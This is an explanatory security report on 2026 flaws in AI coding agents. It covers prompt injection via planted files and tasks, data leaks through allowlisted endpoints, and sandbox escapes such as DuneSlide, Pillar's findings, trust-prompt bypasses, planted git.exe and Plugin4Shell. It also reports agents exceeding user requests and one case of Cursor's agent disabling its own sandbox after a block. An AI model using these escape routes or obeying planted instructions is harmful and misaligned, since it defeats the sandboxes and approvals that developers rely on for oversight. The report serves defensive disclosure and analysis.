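Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent could contact only approved sites, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it. A planted file contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter let the files through because the address was permitted. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's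 own credentials. The company now describes an entry on a list of approved sites as a "capability grant", because it allows everything the site can do.

This suggests that it is better to judge an allowlist by whether a stranger could receive data through the sites on it than by whether those sites are trustworthy. In both cases, Hugging Face's and Anthropic's servers worked as their owners intended.

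### A model that answers the prompts

Sandboxing removes the prompts for actions inside the boundary. For other actions, automatic approval uses a model to check whether each one is safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all offer this option.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project, without a check.
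2. For other actions, such as commands, web requests and edits elsewhere, a quick classifier answers only whether to block. Anthropic tuned it to be suspicious.
3. If it objects, the same model looks again and reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the developer.

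The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Text planted in those pages and files therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent cannot use its explanations to influence the decision. If the agent tries to send a password file to an unknown site, the classifier only needs to detect that the user never asked for this. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning when the text looks like an attack.

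OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. The reviewer can read relevant tool outputs, so it can check where an address or file name came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. However, those outputs may also expose the reviewer to the attacker's text.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing in the project | Actions that would otherwise need a person's approval |
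| Sees what the agent has read | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Real actions refused | 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions | 0.9% of requests |
| Unrequested risky actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Simulated attacks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 attempts to leak data | 0.7% of injections |

The companies used different test cases, so the columns can't be compared directly. OpenAI published most of the Codex figures. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports the last one, that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic injections.

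Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It was measured on actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee asked for, with no attacker involved. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but read too much into something the user had said. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed change is not permission to overwrite the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

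The low rates for simulated attacks deserve some suspicion because they come from fixed cases that the companies generated themselves. In earlier tests of coding agents, attackers who could revise their text did better than those with a single attempt. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee", and the VS Code documentation has a similar warning about Assisted permissions, the editor's version of the feature.

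The risk that automatic approval adds depends on what it replaces. OpenAI says that in its internal use, Codex stopped for a person about 200 times less often with automatic approval than with manual approval. For a developer who would otherwise have switched off every check, a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic admits that it may be less safe for someone who reads each prompt carefully. The risk also depends on whether a sandbox still restricts the agent. Codex's Auto-review does not widen the sandbox for the agent's other actions, while Claude Code's sandbox is a separate option.

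Even a perfectly accurate automatic check can assess only the information available to it. In June 2026, researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated this with a project that contained no malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the project's setup command looked routine but fetched its real instructions from the attacker's server when it ran. The agent, a code scanner and a developer who read every file would all have found nothing wrong.

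0DIN wants coding agents to show what a command will execute. That would help when a command runs a script already on the disk, but it is harder when the content comes from a server, which can send something different each time. 0DIN also advises developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. A sandbox without network access stops the command from fetching its instructions, so there is no need to predict them. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that attackers could get harmful commands past automatic approval in Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

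### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Some researchers have tried to design agents that stay safe even if the model treats every planted instruction as genuine. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by separating the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models.

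In CaMeL, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data against fixed rules. One rule might forbid sending the contents of a private file to an address that came from a web page.

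For the developer who asked for a summary of open issues, the first model would write a plan to fetch the issues, have the second model summarise them and display the result. The sentence in the seventh issue could still spoil the summary, but it could not add a step that creates a file, because the plan was complete before any model read the issue.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data goes, provided the interpreter and its rules are correct, but not whether the second model's text is true or harmless. This gap is serious in programming because the model may write malicious code after reading a hostile file, and the developer will probably run it.

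CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On AgentDojo, a benchmark covering email, banking, travel and workplace chat, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it. The loss would probably be greater in coding, where the next step often depends on what the agent has just read. For example, an agent can't plan how to fix a failing test before it has seen the error message.

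Related designs give up flexibility in other ways. One lets the agent choose from a fixed menu of actions but never see their results. Another requires the agent to commit to a list of tool calls before reading anything. In a third, a separate model processes each untrusted document and may return only a number or a choice from a list. These designs suit narrow jobs, such as labelling incoming issues, better than open-ended programming.

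The vendors' guides to approvals and sandboxing describe no design like CaMeL. The closest thing they describe is a sub-agent, which does part of a task and reports back to the main agent. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of the raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust the report more than it would have trusted the original. Without a strict limit on what the report can contain, it can still include the planted instruction.

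Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less ambitious and easier to apply. It lists three properties of an agent:

- It processes text that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. The rule offers less protection against damage, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change files may still wreck a project that contains no secrets.

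Normal programming has all three properties, so applying the rule strictly would require supervision for most sessions. That would bring back the approval prompts that developers had stopped reading.

Vendors have adopted parts of the rule but do not enforce all of it. With network access off, Codex can read a stranger's code and a company's private files, but its commands cannot send anything out. The protection weakens each time a developer permits another site or connects an MCP server. Under the rule, a safer way to work on an unfamiliar project is to open it in a separate environment with no private code or keys, and to give the agent network access only there.

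## February to July 2026: the DuneSlide flaws in Cursor's sandbox

From version 2, Cursor by default ran its agent's terminal commands in a sandbox without asking the developer to approve them. If planted text took over the agent, the sandbox had to contain the damage. In February 2026, Cato AI Labs, a team led by Itay Ravia, reported two ways to escape the sandbox, which Ravia named DuneSlide. The team was formerly Aim Security's research department and had already found EchoLeak and CurXecute.

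Suppose a developer has connected Cursor to Linear, a task-tracking service, through an ordinary MCP server. The developer asks the agent which tasks are still open, and one of them contains planted instructions. A web page in search results could contain them too. If the model follows the instructions, a working sandbox would still let it ruin the project but would prevent most changes elsewhere on the disk.

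### A boundary drawn from the model's own input

Every terminal command runs in a folder called its working directory. When Cursor's model requests a command, it can specify this folder. If it doesn't, Cursor uses the project's main folder.

Cursor also used the value to set the limits of the sandbox. According to MITRE, a sandboxed command could write to its working directory. This is normally sensible, since test programs often save their results in the folder where they run. But Cursor did not check that the folder belonged to the workspace. If the model named a folder elsewhere on the disk, Cursor let the command write there too. This flaw is CVE-2026-50548.

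The operating system enforced that list correctly. Cursor's mistake was building the list from a value that the model had supplied. Developers who sandbox an agent have to assume that an attacker may control the model, so the model should have no influence over the sandbox's boundary.

MITRE classifies the flaw as path traversal, a category familiar from web servers, where a visitor requests a file by a path that leads out of the public folder. Web programmers learn to distrust anything a visitor types. Ravia points out that a remote attacker normally can't control the working directory of a sandboxed command, which may explain why nobody at Cursor treated it as hostile input. In a coding agent, however, planted text can influence every value in a tool call, including seemingly routine ones like the working directory.

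A safer design bases the list of writable folders on the workspace the developer opened and uses the working directory only to set where the command starts. If the model sets a working directory outside the workspace, the editor can block the command, require the developer's approval, or run the command there without write access.

### A link that Cursor could not resolve

The other flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involved the tool the agent uses to save files. The agent could save files in the workspace without approval, so Cursor had to check whether each file was really inside the workspace.

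Because of symbolic links, a program can't tell from the text of a path alone whether a write will stay inside the workspace. For example, a project might contain a link called "notes" that points to a file in the developer's documents folder. The link is inside the project, but saving to it changes the file outside. A program can find the true destination by following every link in the path, a step called canonicalisation, and then check whether that destination is inside the workspace.

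Cursor tried to resolve paths before saving files but handled failure badly. According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), when Cursor could not resolve a path, it fell back to the original path, which looked as if it was inside the workspace, and saved the file without approval. A hijacked agent could create a link and then make the lookup fail, either by choosing a target that did not exist or by removing permission to read part of the path. The save could still succeed because operating systems treat reading and writing as separate permissions.

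The fallback may have been meant to let agents create new files, which they do constantly. A file that does not exist yet has no location to look up, so a check that refused every failed lookup would have blocked a lot of normal work.

### Failing open and failing closed

A security check fails open if it allows an action when the check cannot be completed, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Neither is always right. An electrically locked fire exit should open in a power cut, because trapping people inside is worse than letting someone in, while a bank vault should stay shut. For a file check, the choice depends mainly on whether an attacker can cause the failure. Cursor's check failed open and an attacker could make it fail, so the attacker could bypass it.

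An editor can fail closed and still let an agent create files. GitHub's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* describes a similar flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose boundary check could accept links to missing files. Version 2026.2.26 fixed the flaw by resolving a link's target through the existing folders on its path. The check now allows a new file in the project because its parent folder is inside the boundary, and it rejects a link to a missing file elsewhere because the nearest existing folder is outside.

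Some lookups will still fail for harmless reasons, such as a folder that the developer's account can't read. The editor could then ask the developer for approval, which would add a click in rare cases. The prompt would have to include a warning that the editor couldn't determine where the file will end up.

The editor also has to write to the same file it checked. Otherwise, a background command could replace a folder with a link between the check and the save. Operating systems can open files in ways that prevent this. DuneSlide did not depend on such timing, but a fix limited to the fallback might leave this gap open. Neither Ravia nor the CVE records explain how Cursor changed its code.

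Claude Code had a related flaw, CVE-2026-39861, which Anthropic has since fixed. Corgea's *Claude Code* reproduces the advisory. A sandboxed command could create a link that led out of the workspace, and Claude Code's own unsandboxed process would later write through it without prompting the user. Neither could write outside the workspace on its own, so testing them separately could have missed the flaw.

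### From one file to control of the account

Someone who can write to certain files on a computer can use them to run code, because the computer acts on those files automatically. A terminal carries out the commands in its startup file each time it opens, and the operating system starts the programs named in another set of files when the user logs in. The attacker may have to wait until the developer next opens a terminal or logs in.

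Both DuneSlide flaws let the agent overwrite the small helper program that Cursor used to start commands inside the sandbox. Later commands then ran without restrictions, so the same planted text could make the agent disable the sandbox and then run whatever the attacker wanted. Ravia's examples are for macOS, but the CVE records list every Cursor version before 3.0 as affected and name no operating system.

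The escape also removed the limit on network access, so a command could read private keys and send them out.

Ravia describes the result as a full compromise of the machine and connected online services. MITRE describes it more narrowly, saying the attacker's code runs with the user's rights. These do not automatically include administrator rights, though that limit is little reassurance for most developers.

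Cursor could have prevented the agent from disabling the sandbox this way by blocking the developer's account from changing the helper program, or by verifying the program's digital signature before each use. The startup files would still have been exposed, because developers need to edit them.

### Reading the severity record

Press reports give DuneSlide a score of 9.8, 9.3 or both. The two scores use different versions of CVSS, so the lower one does not mean that anyone judged the flaws less serious. GitHub, which issued the CVE numbers, scored each flaw 9.3 under version 4.0, and the CVE records contain no other score. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) also lists 9.8 under version 3 but does not name the scorer. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* lists GitHub's 9.3 but no version 4.0 assessment by NVD's own analysts.

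Claude Code's link flaw makes a useful comparison, because it has similar consequences and a very different score. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) lists its ratings.

| Item | DuneSlide (both flaws) | Claude Code, CVE-2026-39861 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 score | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Version 4.0 score | 9.3, critical | 7.7, high |
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
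| Attack requirements | None | Present |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction, version 4.0 | None | Passive |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | High | High |
| Harm to other systems | None | None |

Under version 4.0, the scores of 9.3 and 7.7 differ only because the ratings differ in two answers. "Attack requirements" covers whether the attack depends on conditions in the victim's set-up that the attacker does not control. "None" is defensible for DuneSlide because the agent can find planted text through a web search, without any connected service.

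For user interaction, "Passive" fits the developer's request better than "None". If GitHub had changed only that answer, the score would have been 8.7 and the rating "high". The Claude Code ratings inconsistently use "Passive" under version 4.0 and "None" under version 3.1.

GitHub's rating of the harm to other systems may err in the opposite direction. If GitHub had counted the connected services that Ravia mentions and rated the harm to them as high, DuneSlide would have scored 10.0. A reasonable analyst could therefore have put the flaws on either side of 9.0, where "critical" begins. The scores all reflect the serious harm a successful attack would do, but they indicate almost nothing about how often an attack would succeed.

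There is less evidence about real attacks. On 25 June, CISA recorded no known exploitation of either flaw, but it also recorded that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) notes that the first flaw was not on CISA's list of exploited flaws and reports an estimated 1.0% chance of exploitation within the next 30 days. These entries are only partly reassuring, because an attack through a task description would produce little unusual network traffic before the sandbox failed, so the usual monitoring could miss it.

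### How well "zero-click" fits

The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) explains the label "zero-click": "There is no click to fall for and no approval box to ignore." The label fits DuneSlide better than it fits many attacks on coding agents, because DuneSlide worked with Cursor's default settings, whereas Liu and colleagues had to assume that developers had turned on automatic approval.

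The attack still depended on several conditions. An outsider had to plant the text, and the developer's request had to lead the agent to it. Planting text in a company's task tracker might require an account, or a form that turns customers' messages into tasks. Anyone can publish a web page, but the attacker would have to get it into the results of a search they couldn't predict. The model then had to follow the planted instructions through several tool calls. Ravia gives no success rate and does not name the model he used.

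Some coverage was unclear about the developer's role. SecurityWeek's *Critical Cursor AI Code Editor Flaws* describes a victim who prompts the editor to take in the attacker's payload, which sounds as if the developer directed the agent to a hostile source. In Ravia's account, the agent comes across the payload by accident while handling an unrelated request.

Like the allowlist flaw that danusminimus found, the link flaw allowed a one-click attack. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a version of the link flaw in which the developer clicked "Accept" on an edit, but Cursor did not show the edit's real destination.

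### A report that Cursor first rejected

Ravia published the history of the report along with the flaws:

- 19 February 2026: Cato reports both flaws to Cursor.
- 23 February: Cursor rejects both, because its threat model does not cover misuse of MCP servers.
- 26 February: Cato goes directly to Cursor's security team, which reopens the reports.
- 2 April: Cursor releases version 3.0. It had told Cato the day before that this version would fix the working-directory flaw.
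- 1 June: Cursor confirms that version 3.0 also fixed the link flaw.
- 5 June: the flaws receive their CVE numbers.
- 1 July: Cato publishes its account.

The repair took six weeks, which is respectable for two flaws in the core of a product, especially since the first week was lost to a rejection. The official CVE records did not appear until 25 June, 12 weeks after the release of version 3.0. Vendors often hold back details so that users can update before attackers learn what to look for, but developers who did not know that version 3.0 fixed two critical flaws had less reason to update quickly. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47155* (2026) had already described both flaws on 6 June and told users to install version 3.0. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June, probably because it counted from the publication of the CVE number.

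Cursor's first answer has some merit. Developers choose which MCP servers to connect, and many of these servers run on the developer's own machine with the developer's permissions. A malicious server can do harm without tricking the agent, and no editor can guarantee the safety of everything its users install.

That argument does not fit the attack Cato reported. The server could be a standard integration that worked correctly, such as the official one for Linear. A developer who connects it trusts Linear to deliver the tasks faithfully, but doesn't necessarily trust everyone who can write one.

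Cursor's earlier advice also makes the rejection hard to justify. In November 2025, HiddenLayer (2025) published Cursor's response to a flaw in the command allowlist. Cursor called the list "best-effort, not a security boundary", accepted that prompt injection might bypass it, and recommended the sandbox instead. Cursor can't easily offer the sandbox as better protection against prompt injection and then exclude prompt injection from the attacks the sandbox should withstand.

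Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, a response to a different flaw, described a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories, outside content and MCP servers to bring in. Flaws that depend on malicious input already being there generally fall outside Cursor's bug bounty. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported the same position. It is unclear whether DuneSlide changed this policy.

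A bug bounty's scope determines what a company pays for, and Cursor can still fix flaws outside it, as it did with DuneSlide. But the scope rule led whoever first reviewed Cato's reports to close them, and the two flaws later received critical scores. The reports reached the right people only because Cato persisted. A researcher with less time, or without a company behind them, might have given up after the first refusal.

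Ravia also wrote that Cato was reporting vulnerabilities in all popular coding agents, though he did not name the products or describe the flaws. Other work makes this claim plausible. The Claude Code and OpenClaw flaws show that Cursor's difficulty with links was not unusual. At Black Hat Asia 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026) presented *Bad Vibes*, research on "Pwning Coding Agents 70 Times With The Same Bugs" that included file-system flaws and sandbox escapes.

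### When a program outside trusts a file from inside

Fixing both DuneSlide flaws keeps the agent's writes inside the workspace, but some attacks need only those writes. On 20 July 2026, the security company Pillar published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), which reported escapes from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI coding editor. In most of them, the agent wrote a file where the sandbox allowed it to, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or took instructions from it.

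The idea is similar to that behind Marzouk's attacks, which used editor features that acted on what the agent had written. Pillar's findings show that sandboxing the agent's commands did not solve that problem, because the editor, its extensions and other programs on the machine stayed outside the sandbox.

Tenable's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes a flaw that became public six days before Cato's first report. The agent could write to the settings of Git, the program that records a project's history, and Git would later run commands from those settings outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. Pillar then found that Git can keep the same settings in a folder whose name Cursor's rules did not recognise.

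| Product | What let the agent reach outside the sandbox | Vendor's response, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran a copy of Python that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git read its settings from a folder with an unusual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands listed in a project's hook settings | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker accepted requests from the agent | Fixed, with one advisory |
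| Codex | The allowlist approved a Git command by name and ignored its options | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The sandbox blocked only listed macOS features and missed some | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task file that the agent had written | Accepted as valid, severity lowered |

Hooks are commands that a coding tool runs automatically at certain moments, such as after each edit. Docker is a program that runs other software in containers, and its background service has wide access to the machine. An agent that can send requests to that service can use it to do things the sandbox forbids the agent to do directly.

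The Codex and Docker findings do not depend on a trusted file. The Codex command appeared only to read, but some of its options made it do more. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an approval rule has to cover the whole command, including the folder and settings it runs with. The macOS finding resembles the failure of Cursor's old command denylist, since the sandbox allowed everything not on its list.

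Google lowered the severity of its two flaws on the grounds that they were difficult to exploit, since an attacker would have to fool the user or get them to trust a project with planted text. That is a fair point about likelihood, but it is less convincing as a judgment on a sandbox, because planted text in a project is one of the main dangers a coding agent's sandbox exists to contain.

The table doesn't make it entirely clear who has fixed what. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors had patched and that Google had downgraded its two findings, but the four products come from three companies, including Google. For the Docker problem, Pillar lists three products as fixed but links only to Cursor's advisory, so users of Codex and Gemini CLI can't tell from that link which version protects them.

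Cohen and colleagues recommend that vendors ask for approval when an agent creates or changes anything the machine will run automatically, and that helper programs run under the same restrictions as the agent. They also want editors to record which files the agent wrote, so that other programs can handle those files more cautiously. Like any list of sensitive files, the approval rule can miss some, as the renamed Git folder shows. Restricting the helpers is more thorough but harder, because many are other companies' extensions, designed to have full access to the machine. Pillar sells software to monitor this kind of activity, so it has an interest in the conclusion that a sandbox is not enough, but the fixes and the bounty OpenAI paid independently support the findings themselves.

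Cursor users need version 3.0 or later to be safe from DuneSlide, but version 3.0 does not fix every sandbox escape found since. On 29 July, Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) pointed out that Cursor had disclosed the Python and Docker flaws only in GitHub advisories, without CVE numbers. CVE-2026-73218, which appears to cover the Docker flaw, was published on 11 August.

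That month, Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reported that a setup step in Cursor's command-line agent ran outside the sandbox even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which the sandbox blocked a command and Cursor's agent then turned the sandbox off by itself. Cursor patched this flaw on 1 October.

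## 2026: project files and plugins that run code without the model

Most of the sandbox escapes required the model to follow planted text. Researchers also found flaws that didn't involve the model. In these cases, the coding tool opened a project, read a file in it and started whatever program the file named.

The development tool starts the program without a tool call from the model, so neither a model that resists injection nor a prompt to approve tool calls helps. Often the only protection is the trust prompt that appears when a developer opens the project.

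### What a trust prompt allows

Developers often download a stranger's project to read it, but opening it in an editor could run the stranger's code. In 2021, VS Code added Workspace Trust, which opens folders the developer doesn't trust in Restricted Mode. Developers can still read the code in this mode, but many features that would run it are off.

Command-line coding agents adopted a similar prompt, and a "yes" there can permit more. In Claude Code, for example, it can let the project:

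- start MCP servers with the developer's rights
- run hooks, such as a command at the start of each session
- load settings, including some that decide which tool calls need approval.

Cursor inherited Workspace Trust from VS Code, but its documentation describes the feature as off by default, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Mindgard adds that Restricted Mode disables Cursor's AI features. Users therefore have to trust an unfamiliar project before the agent can help them understand it.

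### Settings that took effect before the answer

Claude Code keeps some settings inside the project so that everyone on a team works with the same configuration. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change how Claude Code behaves on a colleague's machine. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three ways to abuse these settings, based on their work at Check Point.

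For the first, the researchers wrote a hook that opened the computer's calculator at the start of a session. The trust prompt included a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another question after clicking "yes", but the calculator opened immediately. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 by making the warning clearer.

The new warning made it harder to trick a developer into agreeing, so the researchers looked for a way to bypass the prompt. They found two settings that let a project approve its own MCP servers. With these in place, the attacker's program started as soon as the researchers launched Claude Code, and the calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before they had answered it. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in September 2025 by preventing any MCP server from starting until the user approves.

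The third attack stole the developer's API key, the secret that identifies the paying account. A project could set the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code began sending them before the developer had answered the trust prompt. Each request carried the key, so an attacker who controlled the address received it. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2026-21852.

A stolen key could expose a whole team's files, because developers in a company can share a storage area on Anthropic's service. The service did not let users download uploaded files, so Donenfeld and Vanunu asked Claude to copy one and then downloaded the copy.

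ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives the first two flaws scores of 8.7 each and the third a 5.3. This order is defensible even though only the third attack aimed at a team's shared files, because an attacker who can run programs on the developer's machine can probably find the API key there too.

Anthropic took between 19 days and two months to fix each flaw, and Check Point published its account in February 2026, after the last fix. The sources disagree about what that fix did. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has accepted the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* says that Anthropic blocked the setting from project files altogether in version 2.0.65. If Anthropic only delayed the requests, a developer who trusts a malicious project would still give away the key.

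In March 2026, Anthropic fixed another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-33068, in Claude Code 2.1.53. A project's settings could turn off approval prompts and make Claude Code skip the trust prompt.

### TrustFall: what the developer agrees to

By May 2026, Claude Code asked the developer a question and waited for an answer before starting a project's MCP servers. Rony Utevsky of Adversa AI then examined what information the question included in version 2.1.129.

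Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust prompt warned that the project's MCP file could run code and offered to open the project with MCP servers disabled. Anthropic replaced that prompt with a general "safety check" that asks whether the developer created or trusts the project. The new prompt says Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". It does not mention MCP servers, and "Yes" is selected by default.

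A malicious project can list an MCP server and approve it with the settings that Check Point had found. When the developer presses Enter, the server starts outside any sandbox. It can read private keys and other projects anywhere on the disk, so the developer is permitting more than the word "here" suggests.

Adversa AI then tried the attack on three more command-line tools. It worked in all of them after a single keypress.

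| Tool | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Adversa AI concluded that this was a shared convention and that it no longer made sense to report it to each vendor as a separate flaw. That conclusion is debatable, because each company could change its own wording or preselected answer without waiting for the others. One had already made part of this change with the list in Gemini CLI.

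Anthropic declined the report because it regards a "yes" to the trust prompt as consent to everything in the project's configuration. That position contributed to the later argument over whether a trust prompt makes the user responsible. Even so, Claude Code treats two comparable settings differently. It shows a red warning after the trust prompt, with "No, exit" preselected, if a project tries to turn off approval prompts, but it shows no further warning if a project approves its own MCP servers.

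Anthropic told Adversa AI that the settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. Adversa AI has the better argument on this point, because an approved MCP server runs the attacker's program without the model. With approval prompts off, an attacker still has to get the model to do something harmful.

### Build servers have nobody to ask

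Many projects use build servers, machines that automatically test each proposed change. Anthropic offers a ready-made way to run Claude Code in these automated test jobs on GitHub. The jobs have no terminal to show a trust prompt, so Claude Code skips the prompt.

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's GitHub component also enables the project's MCP servers automatically, so an attacker only needs to propose a change that adds a server to the project's MCP file. In a test on Adversa AI's own project, the contents of the build server's environment, including a dummy key, reached an outside address within seconds of the job starting. How much a real attacker would get depends on which keys the job can access, but build servers often hold the keys a company uses to publish its software.

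SecurityWeek quotes Adversa AI's advice to run Claude Code automatically only on branches where somebody has already reviewed the changes. This prevents the attack, but the agent can then no longer look at new proposals before a person does, which is one of the main reasons to put it on a build server. A less drastic option is to keep valuable keys away from those jobs and require human review of any change to the MCP file. Keeping the keys away matters more, because a malicious file that reviewers miss would still let the attacker run a program.

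### Cursor ran hooks written for Claude Code

Pillar's sandbox research included a flaw in Cursor's desktop editor, CVE-2026-48124. Cursor read hooks from a Claude Code settings file in the project and ran their commands at the end of the agent's turn "without dedicated user approval", according to NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*.

The file could come with a malicious project, so the attack did not always need an injection. A hijacked agent could also write the file, and Cursor would then run the commands outside the sandbox. Cohen (2026) treats the flaw as an example of how a compatibility feature can become a way to execute code. Supporting a rival's settings makes it easier for customers to switch or use both products, but Cursor also took on the risks of a file format it did not control. A developer checking a project for anything that might affect Cursor could easily ignore a folder named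 after Claude.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and dates its public record to 15 June, over two months after version 3.0.0 fixed it.

### A planted copy of Git

Editors often use Git to show which files have changed. When Cursor opened a project on Windows, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder. If that folder contained a file named git.exe, Cursor ran it.

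Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* demonstrates this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. When the researchers opened the project, Cursor ran the file repeatedly, opening new calculator windows for as long as the project stayed open. The file only had to have the right name, and no agent or setting was involved.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that Cursor probably asked Windows for "git" without giving the program's full path. Windows may then search the current folder before the system folders. Mindgard had not confirmed this explanation. Garraghan also said that VS Code does not behave this way and that Cursor introduced the problem in its modified version of VS Code.

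The weakness was well known. In 2020, the developers of a program that manages Git passwords fixed a very similar flaw. In June 2026, the security company Cymulate reported that Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and the Codex desktop app also ran a planted git.exe. Copilot CLI did so before displaying its trust prompt. According to The Hacker News, none of the three had a fix as of 4 June. GitHub had paid a bounty but rated the flaw as low severity, Google had accepted the report, and OpenAI had rejected it, arguing that an attacker who can replace git.exe already has access to the system. But an attacker needs no prior access if a developer downloads a malicious project that contains the file.

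Mindgard reported the Cursor flaw on 15 December 2025. As with DuneSlide, the first reviewer closed the report as out of scope, and the bounty platform reopened it after the researchers objected. Cursor then stopped answering, and Mindgard published the details on 14 July 2026. Mindgard said the flaw was still present, but the last version it had tested was 3.2.16, on 30 April.

Cursor fixed the flaw, but the date is uncertain. In a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer noted that press reports had quoted Cursor as saying it addressed the issue on 13 July, the day before Mindgard's publication. The customer could find no advisory or release note confirming this, but had seen that a planted file did not run on a recent version. In its public statement of 15 July, Cursor did not mention a fix and recommended Workspace Trust.

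In August, Cursor updated that statement. The editor now finds Git itself, starts it by its full path and rejects any copy in the open folder. Cursor confirmed in the customer's thread that this was a change to the program, separate from Workspace Trust. The company tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later, though an earlier release may already have contained the fix.

The CVE record is less useful than Cursor's statement for identifying affected versions. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), published on 17 July, lists only 3.2.16 because that was the version Mindgard had tested. A company that searches its machines for that exact version would miss other versions with the same flaw. The record gives severity scores of 8.7 and 8.8 and rates user interaction as "Passive" under CVSS version 4.0, which fits a developer who only opens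 a folder.

### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that the tools did not check

Plugins extend a coding agent. A Claude Code plugin can include MCP servers and skills, which are written instructions added to the model's context. Users find plugins through a marketplace, a list of plugins whose maintainer may review them.

A review offers little protection if the author can change the plugin afterwards. Git gives each saved version of a project, called a commit, a hash, which is a long identifier calculated from its content. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the hash of the version it reviewed, and the coding agent should then install only that version.

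In May 2026, researchers at AIR Security found that Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but did not check which version Git had delivered. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes the flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell. According to Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), AIR informed the vendors in June and published its findings on 17 September.

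The attack relies on an ambiguity in Git, which accepts branch names that look exactly like hashes. A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and developers choose its name. In three of the tools, whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to make Git deliver different code, while the tool still reported that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI downloaded plugins differently, but a similar ambiguity had the same result.

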